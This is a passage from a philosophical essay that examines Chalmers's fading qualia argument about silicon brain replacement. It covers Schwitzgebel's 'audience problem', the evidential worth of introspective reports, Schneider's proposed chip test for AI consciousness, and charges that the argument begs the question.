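Joe could not be corrected in this way, because his judgments would always match Dave's. If surgeons gave him his neurons back, his experience of bright red would return, but he would not notice any improvement, so he could not look back and say he had been wrong, as a recovered patient can.

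Joe could still learn the truth from other people. Suppose a scientist used a well-supported theory to convince him that his experience had faded. Dave would be just as convinced by the same speech in the same circumstances, but he would be wrong. Joe's belief would be true, but his experience would not have helped him reach it.

This makes Joe stranger than any known patient, but it is weaker evidence that he is impossible. Researchers know about mistakes in introspection because something revealed them, such as a patient describing a face behind a fan, or two careful people giving incompatible accounts of ordinary vision. A mistake that never affected what a person said or did would not appear among the known cases, however common it was.

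Someone might find it absurd, and not just unfamiliar, that a person could be wrong about their own headache and never be able to detect the mistake. That judgment relies on the view that experience, by its nature, must be accessible to whoever has it. This view would support Chalmers's argument far better than a survey of ordinary people could, but he can't accept it in full while granting that Joe is logically possible.

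## Whether the argument assumes what it sets out to prove

An argument begs the question if it has a premise that only people who already accept the conclusion have reason to believe. Suppose a lawyer argues that a witness is honest because the witness says so. The witness may well be honest, but the argument gives people who doubt the witness no reason to change their minds.

Critics have accused Chalmers of begging the question in two ways. One accusation is that he asks people who don't trust Robot to trust Joe, the half-replaced person, who is no more trustworthy. The other is that calling a chip a duplicate of a neuron already settles whether the chip can support experience.

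### Believing Joe but not Robot

The fading qualia argument is meant for people who wonder whether Robot feels anything. Robot says it is conscious when asked, as Dave would. Anyone who believed this answer would not need the argument, so the intended audience must think that Robot could give it without being conscious. In a 2022 post, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel points out that Joe gives the same answer for the same functional reasons, so this audience should doubt Joe's answer too. He calls this an "audience problem".

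In a second post with the same title, published in 2024, he considers two systems that are close together in the series. The later one is so similar to Robot that it presumably has no experience if Robot has none. The earlier one may still have some. Anyone who doubts Robot's answers should also doubt the later system's answers, and it would be odd to trust the earlier system completely when it has only slightly fewer chips.

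One could start with Dave, whom everyone trusts, and extend that trust along the series, or start with doubt about Robot and extend it backwards. Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to prefer either direction, or to stop at any particular point. Similarly, if a thermometer works at room temperature and may or may not work in a furnace, you can't tell whether it will be accurate in a hot oven unless you know how it works or test it against another one.

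Chalmers would not avoid the problem by holding that introspection is never wrong. Some philosophers hold this because they count a process as introspection only if it picks up an experience the person is really having. On that definition, if Robot has no experience, some process other than introspection makes it say that it sees bright red. The audience would then have to ask whether Joe is introspecting.

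Alex Popescu, a commenter on the 2022 post, suggests an answer on Chalmers's behalf. Everyone agrees that Joe still has some experience, so on this view he can genuinely introspect. Joe's remaining experience gives him something to introspect, but it doesn't show that his description of the shirts comes from introspecting it, because Robot produces the same description by the same sequence of signals without having any experience.

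### What Joe's answer is worth as evidence

Probabilities make the problem more exact. An answer is evidence for a claim to the extent that the person would be more likely to give it if the claim were true than if it were false:

odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of the answer if the claim is true ÷ chance of the answer if it is false)

Suppose a dentist thinks a patient's gum is equally likely to be numb or not. The dentist prods it, and the patient reports feeling nothing. If 95 per cent of patients with numb gums would say this and 5 per cent of other patients would, the odds that the gum is numb rise from even to 19 to 1.

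Robot would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because its organization guarantees that it says what Dave would say. For the same reason, Joe would say his experience was vivid whether or not it was. The starting odds below are only examples.

| Speaker and claim | Chance of the answer if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: "My gum is numb" | 95% | 5% | 1 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
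| Robot: "I am conscious" | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Joe: "My experience is vivid" | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Questioning Joe further would not settle whether his experience is fading, because he would answer every question as Dave would, and his pulse would stay as steady as Dave's on a lie detector. His answers are therefore not evidence for or against fading.

### The appeal to a simple law

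Chalmers can reply that his argument uses Joe's words only as evidence of what Joe judges, not as proof that those judgments are correct. He expects the judgments to be correct because of a general principle about rational, attentive, conscious beings. The principle does not apply to beings without experience, so one can consistently doubt Robot's answers and apply it to Joe.

Read this way, the argument tests whether a person's opinions are consistent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Robot has no experience. Experience must then have ended abruptly or faded, leaving aside Mogensen's point that consciousness may have no sharp boundary. But suppose the same person also thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that replacement would end experience abruptly and an 8 per cent chance that it would produce somebody as mistaken as Joe. Those two chances add up to 10 per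 cent, which conflicts with the original estimate of 50 per cent.

The person could lower the first estimate to 10 per cent, raise the other two until they add up to 50, or choose figures in between. Any valid argument leaves its audience with a choice like this, so doing so doesn't beg the question. But Chalmers needs a reason for people to keep the 8 per cent figure low, and Joe's answers cannot provide one.

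Simplicity might be an independent reason to accept the argument's premise. Two laws fit every case anyone has observed. The first is that rational, attentive, conscious beings can judge their experience accurately. The second limits this to beings whose brains are made of neurons. Scientists normally avoid such restrictions unless they have evidence for them. For example, they don't propose that gravity works differently for objects no one has weighed.

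Schwitzgebel grants in a 2024 post that treating Dave, Joe and Robot alike would be more elegant in some respects, but replies that the intended audience already suspects that nature is inelegant on exactly this point and so should remain unmoved. This goes too far, because a person can suspect that nature is inelegant and still count inelegance against a theory. Someone who began with no opinion about Robot therefore has some reason to move towards Chalmers's view.

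However, the reason is weaker than the comparison between the two laws suggests. A defender of a biological theory can hold that experience depends on neurons and that judgments depend on functional organization. These two short claims already imply that a half-silicon person could misjudge their experience, so the defender doesn't have to add a special exception about introspection. Chalmers's theory is still simpler, because it makes experience and judgment depend on the same thing. But anyone impressed by that simplicity could have preferred his theory without hearing about Joe. The story of the surgery then mainly shows how wrong people's judgments about their experience could be if the two depended on different things.

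Schwitzgebel accepts a conclusion close to Chalmers's, but he bases it on an argument from alien life that he developed with Pober. *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel 2025) bases that argument on the principle that we should assume humans are not special unless we have evidence that they are.

This argument does not depend on anybody's introspection during surgery. Its conclusion is also weaker than organizational invariance, since it doesn't imply that a silicon copy of Dave would see the same red. Schwitzgebel (2026) remains agnostic about machine consciousness in *AI and Consciousness*, and argues that people will build thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

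### Schneider's chip test

In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposes carrying out gradual replacement as a real test of whether silicon can support consciousness. People might one day want to exchange their brains for silicon ones that last longer and can be backed up. If the silicon brains were not conscious, many would regard the exchange as a form of suicide.

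Schneider gives two reasons for concern. The first is that silicon and carbon differ chemically in ways that matter to life, so the difference might matter to consciousness too. The second is that the human brain already does a lot of sophisticated processing without consciousness, such as turning the light that reaches the eyes into a three-dimensional scene, and a silicon brain might do all of its processing that way.

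Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, explain how the test is supposed to work. Doctors temporarily suppress the activity of one small part of a person's brain and have a chip take over its function. The person then introspects to check whether any experience is missing. The doctors move on to the next part if the person finds no loss, and stop if the person reports one. The chips pass if they replace the whole brain and the person never detects a loss.

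Each chip has to be smaller than the smallest part of the brain that any theory under consideration treats as the basis of consciousness. Any loss of consciousness should then happen piece by piece, leaving the person conscious enough to notice it. Schneider would conclude that silicon is unsuitable only after a long series of failures, because a single failure might mean that the doctors had wired the chip badly.

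If the chips exactly duplicated the functions of the parts they replaced, the test would be useless for the same reason as Chalmers's own version of the experiment, where, as he says, "we know what the result will be".

But Schneider, like Godfrey-Smith, thinks that silicon and neurons will differ at a small enough scale, so she does not expect exact duplicates. She leaves open whether they could match at a larger scale, so the person's answer is not certain in advance.

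| Signals from the chip to the rest of the brain | Experience | What the person says |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Unchanged | "Nothing has changed" |
| Same as before | Partly lost | "Nothing has changed" |
| Different in a way that affects judgment | Unchanged | May report a loss, wrongly |
| Different in a way that affects judgment | Partly lost | May report a loss, rightly |

The test can detect a chip that sends the wrong signals. If a person said after the operation that the left half of the room had disappeared, everyone would have good reason to reject the chip. But the test cannot distinguish the first row from the second, which is what Schneider wants it to do.

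Udell and Schwitzgebel therefore think it has an audience problem too. Schneider does not trust a person with a completely silicon brain who claims to be conscious, but she does trust people who have had only part of their brain replaced. Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to assume that consciousness would disappear while the person was still mostly neural. They add that replacing the brain gradually does not prevent mistakes and may make them easier to make. For instance, people who lose their hearing over many years often don't notice until somebody tests it.

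Schneider makes an exception for "sham" chips, which engineers would design to convince the rest of the brain that nothing was missing. She thinks such chips would be difficult to make and are unlikely. Udell and Schwitzgebel argue, however, that engineers who weren't trying to deceive could produce the same effect, since any good replacement for a region involved in thirst would keep sending the signals that lead a person to judge that they are thirsty. An engineer trying to preserve the person's thirst could build the same chip as one trying to fake it.

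Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a more modest use for the test. Some theorists think that consciousness depends on how the brain is organized at an intermediate scale, larger than a molecule but smaller than the whole brain. If engineers replaced an entire brain at once with a system that passed signals in only one direction, without the loops found in real brains, the system might still behave normally. If they replaced the brain piece by piece, each new piece would have to exchange the right signals with the remaining neurons, and a badly organized piece might fail to do so. But the test checks only the signals between pieces, so it could miss faulty organization inside a chip that sent the right signals to everything around it.

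### What "duplicate" leaves out

The other accusation concerns what the chip has to copy. Chalmers counts a chip as a duplicate if it affects other cells exactly as the neuron did. A defender of a biological theory may think that a neuron also helps to produce experience. By not requiring the chip to do this too, Chalmers seems to assume that a neuron contributes nothing to experience beyond its effects on other cells.

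This objection misreads the argument. "Duplicate" here means a duplicate in function, and Chalmers begins by supposing that Robot, which has only such chips, feels nothing. He could not suppose this if the word already implied that the chips support experience. Similarly, saying that an artificial sweetener tastes exactly like sugar doesn't imply that it has the same calories. Cao and Godfrey-Smith doubt that silicon can duplicate the function of neurons, but that is a separate objection about whether the surgery is possible.

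Some dualists would reject the opening supposition because they think experience is nonphysical but changes how neurons fire. Schwitzgebel says, in reply to a reader, that on this view one would expect chips without experience to fail as functional duplicates, and that people might notice the failure. Such a dualist can agree with Chalmers that a functional isomorph of Dave could not lack experience, but for different reasons.

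Chalmers identifies one way of extending his argument that would be circular. A proof that fading and dancing qualia are logically impossible might show that if one system with a certain organization has an experience, every system with that organization must have it too. It would not show that any system must have experience at all, because the premise that some system does comes from observation. The most promising way to make that premise necessary as well would be to assume analytic functionalism, the view that mental words just mean functional roles, but this is the sort of functionalism the extended argument would be trying to prove.

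The charge of circularity is stronger against the premise that Joe could not be so wrong about his own experience. Rational people can be wrong about almost anything else, including what is in the room, so Chalmers needs to explain why their own experience should be different. He could say that functional organization determines both what people experience and what they judge about it, so the two always match. But that would beg the question, because on a biological theory organization does not determine experience. Block makes a similar complaint about who counts as mentally healthy.

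A different explanation is that a judgment about an experience can contain the experience. When Dave looks at a shirt and thinks "I am having this experience", the bright red is part of his thought, which makes it hard for him to be wrong. Udell and Schwitzgebel call such accounts "containment" views and cite a 2003 paper by Chalmers as an example. This explanation does not assume that organization determines experience.

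However, the idea that a thought about an experience contains that experience creates trouble for another step in the argument. If Joe's experience has faded to pale pink, his thought "I am having this experience" contains pale pink, and it is true. Joe's thought therefore differs from Dave's, even though the two have the same organization, and Joe isn't mistaken in thinking it. Chalmers could point to Joe's other judgments, such as that his headache is throbbing and that the shirts differ in shade. But if those judgments don't contain the experiences they describe, containment doesn't explain why they should be accurate.

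Chalmers can avoid circularity by treating experience and judgment as separate things that in fact go together, which is how he presents the premise in 1995. The premise then does not assume organizational invariance, but it has to rest on evidence that people judge their experience accurately.

### Checking introspection without using it

You can check a thermometer against another measure of temperature. To check whether people judge their experience accurately, you would need another way of finding out what they experience. Researchers learn what other people experience mostly from what they say. In your own case, comparing your judgment that you see red with your experience of red would require another introspective judgment.

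Schwitzgebel argues that every theory of human consciousness relies on introspection, even if its supporters deny it. Without introspection, he asks, why not say that people never have visual experiences, or that they constantly experience their blood pressure? He trusts introspection to reveal an intense headache or a bright red shape straight ahead, but not to settle how much people experience at once.

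Researchers can indirectly check people's judgments about their own experience. People usually give similar descriptions when researchers repeat the same conditions, and people who say that something hurts usually wince and pull away. These checks could reveal someone who answered at random or claimed to be comfortable while screaming. But Joe and Robot would pass them, because passing depends only on how a person's judgments fit with one another and with their behaviour. The checks therefore can't establish that the judgments fit the person's experience.

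Defenders of biological theories have the same problem. They believe that neurons can produce experience because people, whose brains are made of neurons, know by introspection that they are conscious. Both sides start by trusting ordinary people's introspection, so Chalmers does not beg the question by doing so, though the two sides disagree about how far this trust extends.

Schwitzgebel describes a general difficulty with extending findings about humans to other beings. If scientists discovered that one feature always goes with consciousness in people, the finding might hold only for beings that share people's other features, such as a metabolism and an evolutionary history. The same caution applies to the evidence about introspection, which comes entirely from people with brains made of neurons.
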